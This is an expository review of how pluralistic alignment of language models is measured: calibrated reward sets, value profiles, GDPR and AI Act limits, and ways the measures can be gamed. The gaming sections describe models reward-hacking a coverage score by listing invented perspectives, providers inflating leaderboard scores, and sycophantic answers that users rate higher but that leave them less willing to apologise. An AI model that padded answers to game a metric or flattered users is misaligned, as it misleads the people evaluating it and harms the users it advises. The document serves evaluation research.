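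The comparison with demographics isn't quite fair, because a profile is based on the person's own answers to the same kind of question. A developer who has never collected someone's ratings can't write a profile of them. Profiles are also guesses, since several sets of values can explain the same ratings, and their quality depends on the model that writes them. On chatbot toxicity, profiles written by smaller Gemma models led to slightly worse predictions than no information at all. The paper's appendix also gives the groups in the opinion survey the same descriptions as the groups in the toxicity data, which are about tolerance for offensive language. This is probably a copying error, but it means readers can't check what the survey groups stand for.

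### Pairwise calibration

Another approach preserves how people's votes are split without recording anything about the voters. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single reward model with a weighted set of reward models, each representing one consistent point of view. The weights sum to one. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the reward models that score the first answer higher equals the share of people who prefer it.

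Suppose 70% of people prefer A to B. Three reward models with weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 are calibrated on this pair if the first two prefer A and the third prefers B. The error on a pair is the squared difference between the two shares:

Error = (share of reward models preferring A − share of people preferring A)²

The error here is (0.7 − 0.7)² = 0. A single reward model that always ranks A first has a share of 1, so its error is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. A developer can use a calibrated set to tune several language models, then show users a range of answers, let them choose a model, or pick one at random according to the weights.

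Giving every annotator their own reward model would achieve perfect calibration, but a small set of models can come close. If researchers could copy the preferences of k people drawn at random, the expected squared error on a pair of responses that splits people 70–30 would be 0.7 × 0.3 / k. With 21 people that is 0.01, a typical error of 10 percentage points. Nobody can observe a person's complete preferences, so Halpern and colleagues train reward models one at a time, fitting each to the error left by the previous ones.

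They tested this on four datasets, one of which used model-generated scores in place of human votes. On prompts left out of training, sets of two to four reward models had a lower error than any single reward model that always picks a winner could have. Going beyond about six models helped little. The single-model standard is easy to beat, because a model that always picks a winner can only predict 0% or 100%. An ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model can predict any probability in between, so it could match the 70% on this pair exactly. The set adds several different rankings of answers, which a developer can use to train different language models.

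The method needs several votes on each pair, but typical datasets have few. With four voters, the recorded share can only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. On 70–30 pairs, even a perfectly calibrated set would then have an average measured error of about 0.05 (0.7 × 0.3 / 4). This noise adds the same amount on average to every set's score, so it doesn't bias comparisons between sets, but it makes the score itself hard to interpret.

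Pairwise calibration also can't show whether the same people are repeatedly in the minority. Suppose 70% of people prefer A to B on one prompt, and 70% prefer C to D on another. The same 30% could be in the minority on both prompts, or the two minorities could differ.

| Preferred answers | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | 70% | 40% |
| A and D | 0% | 30% |
| B and C | 0% | 30% |
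| B and D | 30% | 0% |

If a model always gives A and C, 30% of the first population never get the answer they prefer, while everyone in the second gets at least one answer they prefer. Both populations split the same way on each pair, so the same reward models are calibrated for both. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge this limit and don't try to recover hidden groups.

They also prove that a developer can remove reward models with extreme views without losing much calibration. The aim is to exclude views that most annotators would strongly reject, but a reward model's extremeness depends on how often it disagrees with randomly chosen people, so a harmless minority with consistently unusual preferences could also count as extreme. The calibration measure would barely change if that minority were removed. Removing a reward model with a weight of 3% changes the share on any pair by at most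 3 percentage points, for an error of at most 0.0009.

### Distributional preference learning and latent groups

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell introduced distributional preference learning in 2023 to deal with hidden context, their term for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the data, such as who the annotator is. Their method gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of the single score an ordinary reward model gives, and a wide range is a sign that people may disagree about the answer.

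The method can estimate this range from pooled comparisons because a divisive answer's win rate changes less with the quality of its opponent. Suppose answer A is worth 1 to half of people and 0 to the rest, while B is worth 0.5 to everyone, so both have the same average value. Against an answer worth 0.2 to everyone, B always wins and A wins half the time. Against one worth 0.8 to everyone, B always loses and A still wins half the time. A cautious developer could then rank answers by the low end of their estimated ranges, which would favour B.

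The result shows that some people dislike A, but it doesn't identify them. As Sorensen and colleagues point out, methods that model only the spread of answers don't reveal which raters disagree or why. Like pairwise calibration, these methods therefore can't show whether the people who dislike A are the same ones who dislike the model's next answer.

Researchers don't need demographic data to show that the same people's preferences repeatedly lose out. They do need to link each person's choices, which they can do with a random identification number. Methods such as MaxMin-RLHF can then infer latent groups, which are sets of people whose choices follow a similar pattern. OvertonBench also groups people, but by their votes on statements.

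Latent groups are hard to interpret. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a group that predicts choices well may not correspond to a stable value, a community or a social group. They recommend checking whether the same groups appear when researchers resample the data, whether the groups predict answers to new questions, and whether they predict better than simple descriptors or a few earlier answers. Researchers who name a group, for example "people who value tradition", should check the name with the people it describes.

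### Harm in a group that nobody recorded

Suppose 2% of users are blind and use screen readers, software that reads text aloud. A model often draws diagrams out of punctuation marks, which the software reads as a meaningless string of symbols. The model satisfies 10% of these users and 80% of everyone else, or 78.6% of users overall. If nobody recorded who uses a screen reader, every alternative described above could miss the problem.

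Clustering people by opinion would spread screen-reader users across the clusters, because blind people hold the same range of political and moral views as others. Pairwise calibration and distributional preference learning use comparisons between answers, which can't reveal the problem if both answers include a diagram. If only one does, screen-reader users can shift the vote by at most 2 points. A method that infers latent groups might find people who consistently avoid diagrams, but only if it has enough of their choices, and it wouldn't show that they use screen readers.

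The worst-served fifth of users would include most of the affected people, but they would be a small part of that group, because about a fifth of all other users are also dissatisfied, for other reasons. A developer who measured the group's satisfaction would see a low score without learning that a simple change of format would help.

Researchers could discover such a problem without a demographic field by asking people why they disliked an answer, or by recruiting testers through organizations for blind people. But to measure how much worse the model serves blind users, they have to know which ratings those users gave. Sorensen and colleagues also say that demographics are still worth collecting to check for disparities between groups, even though value profiles usually predict individuals better.

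### What collecting the data costs

A rare combination of demographic traits that lets a model identify an annotator can also let a person do so. In one of the datasets that Orlikowski and colleagues used, 16 of the 261 annotators shared the most common combination of age, gender, race and education, but many had a combination that no one else shared. Removing names from such a file doesn't make it anonymous, and anyone who identified an annotator could read all of that person's ratings.

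Value profiles don't use demographic data, but they create a different privacy risk. A person who agrees to rate jokes may not expect a model to infer their politics from the ratings. Sorensen and colleagues suggest letting people write or edit their own profiles, so that they decide what to reveal. Assigning people to broad clusters instead of writing individual profiles would also reveal less about each person.

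Demographic categories that suit one dataset or country often don't suit another. Bumiputera status is very important in Malaysia but has no counterpart in a US census, and HUMAINE needed different political categories for the US and the UK. Categories can also differ between datasets from the same country. Occhipinti and colleagues left out a safety dataset partly because it recorded generations instead of age bands. Wu and Bodhwani add that the same label can change meaning between surveys and social settings.

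Even when a dataset includes demographic data, some groups may be too small to report results for. To get stable estimates, Occhipinti and colleagues removed categories with too few annotators. This excluded about 6% of the annotators, including everyone who was non-binary or Hispanic. The remaining two genders, three races, eight age bands and three levels of education still allow 144 combinations, and the smallest dataset had 237 annotators, so the researchers never combined more than two attributes.

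### What EU law allows

Unless an exception applies, Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing data on racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, health, sex life or sexual orientation, as well as genetic data and biometric data used to identify someone. Age, gender, education and income aren't on this list, although the regulation's ordinary rules still apply to them. Information about blindness would normally count as health data. A value profile that describes a named person as economically conservative would probably count as data on political opinions, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that the article also covers information that indirectly reveals sensitive facts.

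For paid annotators, the most practical exception is explicit consent to a specified purpose. People must be free to refuse and able to withdraw later, which is easier to arrange in a study than among millions of chatbot users. The regulation also allows processing for scientific research or statistics if EU or national law permits it and sets suitable safeguards.

Article 10(5) of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk AI systems process sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data, withhold it from other parties, record why they needed it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. The ban on sharing the data would make it hard to involve an outside evaluator.

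High-risk systems include those used in hiring, education, credit scoring and law enforcement, as well as safety components of some regulated products. A general chatbot isn't high-risk just because many people use it. The permission also concerns bias that could affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to illegal discrimination, so a finding that younger people prefer another model's style would be unlikely to qualify.

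The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would move the permission to a new Article 4a. It would also extend the permission, where necessary and proportionate, to companies that deploy high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The 2024 text does not cover a bias test of an ordinary chatbot, but the proposed wording could, so whether a developer can rely on the permission for such a test may depend on which version of the Act is in force at the time.

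## Which measures can be gamed?

Gaming a measure means raising its score without serving the people in its reference population any better. Developers use these scores to compare and advertise models, and sometimes to train them, so they have reasons to raise a score in the easiest way. Gaming can also happen without bad intent, because training pushes a model towards whatever is rewarded, even when its developers chose the measure in good faith.

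Noise moves a score up or down at random, and it shrinks as researchers collect more data. Gaming, by contrast, moves the score in one direction, and collecting more data doesn't remove it. Developers can still use noise to game a measure. If a developer evaluates the same model ten times, the scores will differ slightly, and publishing only the highest will usually overstate how good the model is.

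### Listing more views

A model can raise its coverage score by listing every position it can, because invented views don't lower coverage. Suppose people hold 5 of 20 conceivable positions on a question, and a model can't identify which 5. If it names 5 positions at random, its average coverage is 0.25. If it names all 20, its coverage is 1, although it still can't identify the 5 that people hold, and the reader has to sort them from the invented ones.

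In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic trained small open models on a coverage score. They used a dataset of everyday moral situations, each with at least five perspectives that language models had written and people had reviewed. The model wrote several answers to each prompt, and training favoured those that earned more reward than the others. An answer could earn up to 1.5 points for covering the reference perspectives, up to 0.3 for keeping its own perspectives distinct, and up to 0.2 for its format.

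The researchers built in several checks against padding:

- Software masked words taken from the prompt, so that echoing the question earned less credit.
- Each perspective in the answer could match only one reference perspective, and each had to be the other's closest match.
- The distinctness reward fell as more of the answer's perspectives duplicated one another.
- Near-identical lines cost the answer up to 0.2 points.

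Without the distinctness reward, answers kept getting longer after about 20 training steps, while with it their length levelled off. Fu, Son and Bogunovic describe this growth as reward hacking. In a separate test that supports this, another model estimated how strongly an answer implied each reference perspective. On situations with five perspectives, the longer answers scored no better than the shorter ones (53.9 against 54.6 out of 100).

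These checks weaken the incentive to pad but don't remove it. The coverage reward rises by 0.3 for roughly each additional fifth of the reference perspectives covered. A few duplicates lower the distinctness reward by 0.1 and deduct up to 0.2 for repetition, so padding that raises coverage by one step can still leave the total reward no lower. Making the distinctness reward as large as the coverage reward isn't a solution, because the score on the separate test then fell from 54.6 to 43.7.

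A model can invent perspectives without penalty, as long as they differ from one another. One trained model listed 13 perspectives when asked about stealing from a corrupt government to repay the people that government had robbed. It listed "rule of law" and "duty to uphold the law" separately. It also included the objection that the theft might invade the privacy of public officials, which few people would probably care about in this case.

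### Moving the clusters, the cut-off or the question

An evaluator can raise coverage by merging clusters, without changing the model. Suppose 55 people share a view and rate an answer 4.3 on average, while five others, each in a cluster of their own, rate it 2. With a cut-off of 4, the answer covers one of the six clusters, so coverage is 0.17. If the evaluator merges the five people into the large cluster, its average rating becomes 4.1 and coverage rises to 1. Weighted coverage rises only from 0.92 to 1, so it is harder to manipulate this way.

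Splitting a view can also raise the score. An answer that covers one view out of three scores 0.33, but if the evaluator divides the covered view into two, the same answer scores 2/4, or 0.5. Wu and Bodhwani similarly point out that when a system gives every perspective equal weight, splitting a perspective increases its influence even though nobody has changed their mind.

For each question on OvertonBench, Poole-Dayan and colleagues tried 54 combinations of clustering settings, with five random starting points each. They kept the grouping that separated participants' votes most cleanly, which is a sound rule because it doesn't depend on how any model scored. An evaluator who looked at the models' scores first could have picked from 270 groupings per question.

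The paper also tested cut-offs from 3.6 to 4. The top three models stayed the same, but the full ranking changed more than the paper suggests by calling it highly robust. The median rank correlation with the original order was 0.64, which means that about 5 of the 28 pairs of models switched order.

Changing the question that the judge answers can matter even more. When Fu, Son and Bogunovic used OvertonBench, they told the LLM judge to look for at least one clear perspective in the answer that matched the person's view, instead of judging how well the whole answer represented that view. They say that the original prompt tends to favour answers that take one side, and they acknowledge that the new prompt measures something else. They had also trained their models to do what the new prompt measures. A person who finds their view in the ninth sentence of a long list may not feel that the answer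 represents them, so the trained models' higher scores don't show that the people in OvertonBench would rate their answers higher.

### Knowing the survey without changing the answers

Survey results are public, so a model can learn them as facts. In the car-free streets example, where residents split 50%, 30% and 20%, a developer could train a model to state those percentages whenever someone asks for them. When users ask what the city should do, the same model might argue for a broad expansion 98% of the time and for each of the other two positions 1% of the time. Its total variation distance from the survey results would then be 0 on the stated percentages and 0.48 on its ordinary answers. A report that gave only the 0 would correctly show that the model knows the survey results, but would badly mislead readers about how it behaves.

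The two can differ widely without any deliberate training, as they did for GPT-4 in the tests by Meister and colleagues. Tuning one temperature setting closed most of that gap, lowering GPT-4's distance on option probabilities from 0.550 to 0.273, though it barely helped Llama 3 (0.495 to 0.469). The tuning didn't teach GPT-4 anything new about Democrats or women. The improvement is gaming if the developer uses the new setting only during the test, but if the deployed model uses it too, users do get more varied answers.

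Matching only the national total is another cheap route, since opposite errors about two groups can cancel.

### Option order, wording and forced choices

A model's answers to a survey question can depend on the order in which the options are listed. Suppose 60% of people support a policy. A model would support it 40% of the time if order had no effect, but it is 20 percentage points more likely to choose whichever option comes first. With "support" listed first, the model supports the policy 60% of the time, matching the survey exactly. With "oppose" first, it supports the policy 20% of the time and misses by 40 points. Averaging the model's answers over both orders gives the true error of 20 points, but an evaluator who tries both and reports only the better one can publish a perfect score.

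Forcing a model to choose an answer can change what it appears to believe. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger et al., 2024) tested this with a popular political quiz. Models gave substantially different answers when they didn't have to pick one of the quiz's options. Their answers also changed with the wording of the instruction that forced a choice, with paraphrases of the quiz's statements, and when the models could reply at length.

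Those models are old, and newer ones may be steadier. Fu, Son and Bogunovic reported in 2026 that their trained models' coverage barely changed across three differently worded prompts. Translating the prompts into Chinese lowered one model's score from 71.6 to 59.1, although the scoring software may be less accurate in Chinese. Listing perspectives is a different task from choosing a survey option, so this is only indirect evidence about survey scores. In October 2026, Wu and Bodhwani still asked researchers to report the order of the options, the prompt format, the temperature and the number of samples. Anyone who publishes a survey score can easily test its stability by reversing the order of the options and rewording the question.

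### Choosing which model to publish

Because people give the ratings, a list of invented positions won't automatically raise them, but style can. HUMAINE's participants tended to rate a model they liked higher on everything, so a more pleasant manner will probably raise scores on trust too. Flattery can win votes in the same way without helping people, and can even leave them worse off.

Developers can also submit many models and publish only one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Chatbot Arena let a small group of providers test several variants privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most during the period studied. In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the highest score by about 100 points, a lead that corresponds to winning about 64% of decisive votes. The researchers also tested this on the real site, where multiple submissions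 gave an advantage even when the underlying models were identical.

The Arena's operators disputed the study, arguing that any provider could submit more models and that one provider's extra tests did not treat another unfairly. Their argument is somewhat persuasive when the variants differ, because choosing the one people like best is an ordinary way to improve a product. But it is not persuasive for identical models, because their scores differ only by chance.

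However, if ten identical variants each received 3,000 votes, luck alone would put the highest scorer only about 10 points above its true score on average. A gain of 100 points therefore requires real differences between variants, fewer votes, or both. Whether any real differences serve people depends on what the winning variant does better, which can't be determined from the votes.

Publishing only the best of several variants inflates scores more in small groups. HUMAINE's smallest group made about 132 comparisons per model. If a developer tested ten identical variants on that many votes each and published the best, it would show a win rate of about 57% instead of 50%, ignoring ties. HUMAINE's method of shrinking extreme group scores towards the average would remove part of this inflation, but a plain table of win rates would not.

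Providers don't have equal access to the votes either. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts the leaderboard study's finding that the Arena showed proprietary models more often than open ones and removed fewer of them. Developers of proprietary models therefore collected more data about what the site's visitors ask and prefer, which they could use to fit their models to the site. Private testing and unequal access show that a provider can inflate a score, but not that persuasion inflates it, so the 2026 paper goes beyond the evidence when it concludes that such leaderboards seem to measure how persuasive answers are to typical users.

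### Redrawing the groups or the list of answers

Worst-group satisfaction can rise through arithmetic alone. Suppose a model serves three groups as follows.

| Group | Share of users | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| X | 5% | 0.30 |
| Y | 15% | 0.80 |
| Z | 80% | 0.90 |

Group X has 5% of users and a satisfaction score of 0.30, which is the worst-group score. Group Y has 15% of users and a score of 0.80. If the evaluator combines X and Y into a group called "other", the worst-group score rises to (0.05 × 0.30 + 0.15 × 0.80)/0.20, or 0.675. If the evaluator instead drops every group with less than 10% of users, it rises to 0.80. Both choices can look routine, because researchers often merge or exclude small groups, whose estimates are unreliable. Unless the evaluator made the choice before seeing the results, a reader can't tell whether it was meant to raise the score.

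Distortion has a similar weakness, because its numerator depends on which answers the evaluator includes. In the example where answer A has an average utility of 0.33 and answer B has 0.70, a model that always gives A has a distortion of 2.1. If the evaluator leaves out B and the best remaining alternative is worth 0.35, the distortion falls to 1.06, close to the ideal of 1, even though users still get an answer worth less than half as much as B, which the model could have given.

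### Annotators who exaggerate

The people who supply the judgments can also manipulate a measure. Suppose two annotators, Mia and Tom, rate two answers from 0 to 100, and the developer trains the model to give the answer with the higher average.

| | Mia's true value | Tom's true value | True average | Mia's exaggerated rating | Average with Mia's exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 60 | 40 | 50 | 100 | 70 |
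| Answer B | 50 | 55 | 52.5 | 0 | 27.5 |

With honest ratings, the model gives B. If Mia exaggerates her ratings, it gives A, which is worth 10 points more to her and 15 points less to Tom. Reported satisfaction rises from 52.5 to 70, while true satisfaction falls from 52.5 to 50. Asking people to compare answers instead of rating them doesn't prevent this, because someone can rank a strong rival to their favorite below an answer they like less.

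A rule for combining preferences is strategyproof if nobody can get a result they truly prefer by misreporting. According to Wojtowicz and colleagues, this requires that each person in effect face a menu of possible models that depends only on other people's reports, and that the rule give them their favourite from that menu. Exaggerating then achieves nothing, because it can't add anything to the menu.

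They show that two kinds of rule meet the condition, assuming that each person's utility is a weighted sum of features of the answers:

- **Voting by issues:** for each choice that the model will face, the rule counts only which answer each person prefers, and takes a vote.
- **Random dictatorship:** the rule picks one person at random and follows that person's preferences on everything. Lying can only hurt someone who is picked, and makes no difference for anyone else.

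Both rules give people no reason to lie, but they ignore how strongly people feel. In the earlier population, where 60% slightly prefer A and 40% strongly prefer B, a vote selects A, for an average utility of 0.33. A random dictator selects A 60% of the time, for an average of about 0.48. Always choosing B would give 0.70, but to discover that, the developer has to ask how strongly people feel, and people can exaggerate their answers.

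Wojtowicz and colleagues find that ordinary RLHF resembles a random dictatorship when everyone chooses with perfect consistency and each annotator supplies the same share of the labels on every question. Real annotators choose inconsistently, so the result is more useful as a reference point than as protection against gaming.

Their analysis assumes that people report their preferences directly, but developers have to estimate preferences from noisy comparisons. In 2026, Kleine Buening and colleagues addressed this problem with an approximately strategyproof method. It estimates each annotator's preferences from their comparisons, then combines the estimates with a median instead of a mean. If three people's weights on brevity are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, the median is 0.3, and it stays at 0.3 even if the third person claims a weight of 100.

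The risk that annotators will misreport their preferences depends on who they are. A paid worker who will never use the model has little reason to misreport, but members of a campaign group who volunteer for a public consultation on how a model should discuss abortion have a strong reason to.

### Near-duplicate answers

Whoever supplies the candidate answers can also influence the result. RLHF in effect ranks answers by their average win rate, which depends on the other candidates. Suppose A beats B in 60% of comparisons and C in 55%, while B beats C in 70%. The first row of results below uses A, B and C as the candidates, and the second adds a paraphrase of C that people judge the same way as the original.

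| Candidates | A's average win rate | B's average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 57.5% | 55% |
| A, B, C and a paraphrase of C | 56.7% | 60% |

Adding the paraphrase puts B ahead of A, even though nobody's opinion has changed and most people still prefer A to B. This can happen by accident, when a model paraphrases itself, or on purpose, when someone wants B to win. A leaderboard that fits the same formula has the same weakness in principle, because a provider that enters several near-identical models changes what the other models are compared against.

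Halpern and colleagues describe a standard for resisting this, called robustness to approximate clones. When someone adds a near-copy of an answer, the copy must get almost the same reward as the original, and the rewards of all other answers must barely change. Procaccia and colleagues proved that ordinary Bradley–Terry reward learning does not meet this standard. Their remedy places the answers in a mathematical space where similar texts lie close together, and weights each answer by the share of the space that is closer to it than to any other answer. In the example, C and its paraphrase would split C's weight, and A would lead again by 57.5% to 55%.

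The guarantee holds only for the similarity measure the software uses. If the software places two paraphrases far apart, each gets nearly a full weight, so someone who knows how the measure works could write paraphrases that the software scores as dissimilar. The proof also assumes that people's preferences change smoothly as an answer changes. A one-word edit that reverses the meaning of a medical instruction would violate that assumption.

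Nash learning, which compares models by direct win rates, is only partly protected against gaming. Exact copies don't affect its solution, but near-copies can, however small the difference.

### How well the defences work

Reporting validity beside coverage counters padding only if answers must also meet a minimum validity. In the example with 20 conceivable positions, a model that names 5 at random has an average validity of 0.25, and so does a model that names all 20. The longer list raises coverage from 0.25 to 1 without lowering validity. A developer who required a validity of at least 0.8 would reject both answers.

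Held-out questions show whether a gain depends on the material used in training. Fu, Son and Bogunovic trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that scored 46.7 on test questions from the dataset it was trained on, ahead of the much stronger GPT-5.4 at 39.2. On OvertonBench's questions, GPT-5.4 led by 0.441 to 0.359, even with the altered judge prompt. The small model still beat its untrained version there (0.326), so the training had taught it something general.

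The held-out questions also have to differ enough from those the model was given or trained on. In one set-up, Meister and colleagues gave models a group's real answers to the five survey questions most similar to the one being tested. That is a fair test of a model that will have such data in use, but the model could score well largely by copying those answers. Wu and Bodhwani warn that benchmarks with different names can draw on the same surveys, so a question that looks new may already have appeared in training. Holding out whole topics, or polls taken after training, is safer than holding out random questions.

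Fresh raters protect against lucky selection. If a provider picks its best variant using one set of votes and the leaderboard publishes a score from another set, the 10 points gained by luck when choosing among identical variants disappear on average. Fresh raters don't help against a style that appeals to everyone, because they will like it as much as the earlier raters did.

Fresh raters also have to come in early enough. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that developers train many variants, rank them with the LLM judge, keep the best four to six, repeat the cycle, and pay for human ratings only for the finalists. This saves money, but every round favours variants that the judge overrates. The judge had already ranked one model first when people ranked it seventh. Human raters who see only the finalists can't bring back a better variant that the judge discarded in the first round. Developers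 could check for this by having people rate a small random sample of the rejected variants in each round.

Choosing the clusters, cut-offs and candidate answers in advance, along with the groups, takes almost no effort and removes most of the evaluator's ways to game the measure. An evaluator can still choose bad ones, but publishing the individual ratings, with privacy protections, lets outsiders try others.

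Tests on ordinary conversations can reveal a gap between the percentages a model gives when asked about people's opinions and the answers it gives users. An evaluator can ask for the percentages, then separately ask the question as a user would, many times and in several wordings, and report both distances. This is slower because someone has to classify the free-form answers, and using an LLM judge to classify them introduces its own errors.

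Reporting several measures together helps when gaming one lowers another or leaves it unchanged. Listing every position raises coverage but should lower validity, and probably ratings too if readers find the answer tedious. Redrawing the groups can raise a group-based score but doesn't change the average over all people. Reporting several measures helps less when they all share a flaw. Fu, Son and Bogunovic used three tests, but a model scored the answers in all of them, so a bias towards tidy lists of perspectives could have raised every score. Having several measures also lets a developer choose which results to report, unless it commits to reporting all of them.

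### From easiest to hardest to game

No experiment has tried to game all these measures under the same conditions, so the order below is based on how much work each method of gaming takes and how easily a reader could detect it.

| Measure, from easiest to hardest | Cheapest way to raise the score | Why it ranks here |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-group satisfaction, groups chosen after the results | Merge or drop the worst group | It needs no change to the model, and readers may never see the original groups |
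| Distortion over a chosen set of answers | Leave out the best alternative | It needs no change to the model either, but readers can inspect the list of answers |
| Match to survey opinion, from stated percentages | Train the model on published results | The target is public, and the model's ordinary answers can stay the same |
| Coverage, scored by an LLM judge | List more views | Training finds this method without help, though long lists are easy to notice |
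| Ratings by group on a public leaderboard | Test many variants and publish the best | It takes several models and many votes, and new votes undo the part due to luck |
| Coverage, rated by the people who hold the views | Write in a style that makes many people feel included | Each view has to satisfy its own holders, and adding one may put off others |
| Worst-group satisfaction, fixed groups and fresh raters | Flatter everyone | The trick has to work on every group, including the one that likes the model least |

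Worst-group satisfaction appears at both ends of the table because how easily it can be gamed depends mostly on how the groups are chosen, rather than on the formula. Coverage also appears twice because one version uses software to judge whether an answer represents people's views, while the other asks those people.

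## Do higher scores mean that users are better off?

A model can earn its scores honestly and still leave people worse off. Suppose the user with the student loan hates being in debt, and both answers recommend early repayment, with B adding a caveat about keeping some savings in case of job loss. A measure could track any of four things about this user:

- **Feeling represented:** the user recognizes their own dislike of debt in answer A.
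- **Choosing:** the user picks A over B because it is shorter and more decisive.
- **Judging on reflection:** a week later, after hearing about layoffs at work, the user decides that B was the better answer.
- **Being better off later:** the user follows A, loses their job and has to borrow again at a higher interest rate.

Answer A does better on the first two and answer B on the last two. The table shows which of the four each measure is closest to.

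| Measure | What researchers record | Closest to |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage, rated by the people who hold the views | Whether an answer represents the rater's view | Feeling represented |
| Coverage, scored by an LLM judge | Whether an answer seems to contain a view | A prediction of feeling represented |
| Match to survey opinion | How often the model and people give each answer | None of them, since nobody reacts to the model's answer |
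| Ratings by group | What people prefer just after reading an answer or talking to a model | Choosing |
| Worst-group satisfaction | Satisfaction scores, usually immediate ratings or predictions of them | Choosing |
| Distortion | What answers are worth to people, usually inferred from their choices | Choosing |

None of these measures shows what users would think on reflection or how things turn out for them later. The coffee ratings come closest, because people had already tasted each coffee, and people drink coffee mostly for enjoyment. Someone who rates advice about a loan hasn't yet seen the results of following it.

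### Why preferences and welfare can differ

One theory of welfare holds that people are better off to the extent that they get what they prefer. This theory is attractive when people disagree, because defining welfare by goods such as pleasure, health or friendship requires ranking them, and any single ranking overrules the people who would rank them differently. People also usually know more about their own circumstances than a developer does.

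There are at least four ways in which satisfying a preference can fail to help:

- **Mistaken beliefs:** someone may prefer a confident medical answer because they don't know it is wrong.
- **Short-term appeal:** an answer may be pleasant to read and useless a month later.
- **Changed preferences:** a product may lead people to want more of it, so their preferences before and after using it give different verdicts.
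- **Effects on other people:** advice that pleases one side of a quarrel may hurt the other side, who never rated it.

The economist John Harsanyi tried to fix the theory by counting only the preferences people would have if they knew all the relevant facts and reasoned carefully. This deals with mistaken beliefs and much of the problem of short-term appeal. But nobody can observe such preferences, and a developer who guesses at them may be substituting its own. His approach also does little about changed preferences, since well-informed people can still want different things depending on what they are used to.

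The philosopher Derek Parfit raised a different problem. In his example, you meet a stranger who is ill and hope they recover. They do, but you never hear of it. Your preference is satisfied, yet it is hard to see how your life has gone any better. Many of the preferences that surveys record are also about something other than the respondent's life. Someone who wants more spending on education has a view about the country, and a chatbot that shares it doesn't improve that person's life just by agreeing.

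The theory works well enough in many cases if its defenders limit it to preferences about one's own life. For example, many disagreements between annotators are about length, and a reader's preference is probably the best available evidence about which length suits them. The gap between what people prefer and what is good for them matters more for advice and emotional support, where an answer can affect what people do next.

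### Survey-aligned answers and national values

OvertonBench, the survey-matching studies and the tests of worst-group satisfaction measured only answers, ratings or predictions. None followed people to see whether users of a higher-scoring model fared better. The closest evidence is on the narrower question of whether a model that matches a survey also seems representative.

Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, started with the Integrated Values Survey, which covers 92 countries. They had language models write everyday dilemmas for each of 2,000 respondents in 20 countries. Each dilemma had one answer that fitted the respondent's values and one that didn't. They then tuned separate copies of a small Llama model on data from individual countries.

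To test the result, the researchers recruited 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan. Each person read ten pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote which, and picked the answer in each pair that was "more typical of values commonly held" in their country. The table shows how often participants picked the survey-aligned model's answer.

| Compared with | India | Brazil | Japan | Overall |
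|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original model (104 people) | 72% | 58% | 71% | 66% |
| A model tuned on Community Alignment (72 people) | 62% | 52% | not tested | 57% |

Neither of the Brazilian results differs reliably from the 50% expected by chance, nor does the overall 57%. The researchers also used the 36 dilemmas, out of 900, on which the two models' automated scores were furthest apart, so the preference would probably be weaker on ordinary questions.

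An automated test had compared the models' answers with GLOBE, a separate study of national cultures. On that test, tuning reduced the error by 15.7% for Japan, the smallest reduction among the five countries tested, so Brazil's was at least as large. Yet Japanese evaluators clearly preferred the tuned model's answers, while Brazilian evaluators hardly did. Three countries are too few to establish a pattern, but this result is a reason not to assume that people will notice when an automated score improves.

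Agarwal and colleagues asked evaluators what was typical of the country because they couldn't recruit representative samples, and their evaluators were disproportionately young and male. The wording makes sense for that purpose, but it doesn't ask people which answer they would want, or even which one represents their own view, as OvertonBench does. The dataset reproduces respondents' values as they stated them, including the view that men should have more right to a job than women. If a woman asked a model that reflected those values whether to compete with a man for a promotion, the answer could be typical of her country even though it was bad for her.

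### Flattering answers

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them whether or not they are right, is a useful test case because people tend to like it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 adults in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute that Reddit users had judged to be their fault, then read a single answer. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model for eight turns. The researchers randomly assigned participants to answers that either took their side or criticized their actions.

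The table shows the flattering answers' effect compared with the critical ones, in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | People | Rated quality of the answer | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the answer's style | 804 | +0.64 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dispute, varying the stated source | 801 | +0.90 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
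| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +0.46 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

People rated the flattering answers 9% to 15% higher, and these answers made them 10% to 28% less willing to apologize or make amends. In an exploratory analysis of letters that participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read critical answers apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattering ones.

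The effect on willingness to make amends is clearly bad in the imagined disputes, where outsiders agreed that the participant was at fault. In the live chats, some participants may have been in the right, in which case refusing to apologize could be reasonable. The comparison answers also disagreed with people instead of staying neutral, so part of the gap may come from criticism making people more apologetic. Cheng and colleagues considered a neutral comparison, but people often took neutral answers as agreement.

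Breaking the ratings down by group would probably not have exposed the problem. The researchers tested whether demographics, personality or familiarity with AI changed how much people preferred the flattering answers, and found no significant differences. Flattery would therefore tend to raise every group's ratings, including those of the worst-served group. The effect of flattery on people's judgment was broadly similar across demographic groups, though it was stronger among people who saw the adviser as objective and, in one experiment, among those with positive attitudes to AI.

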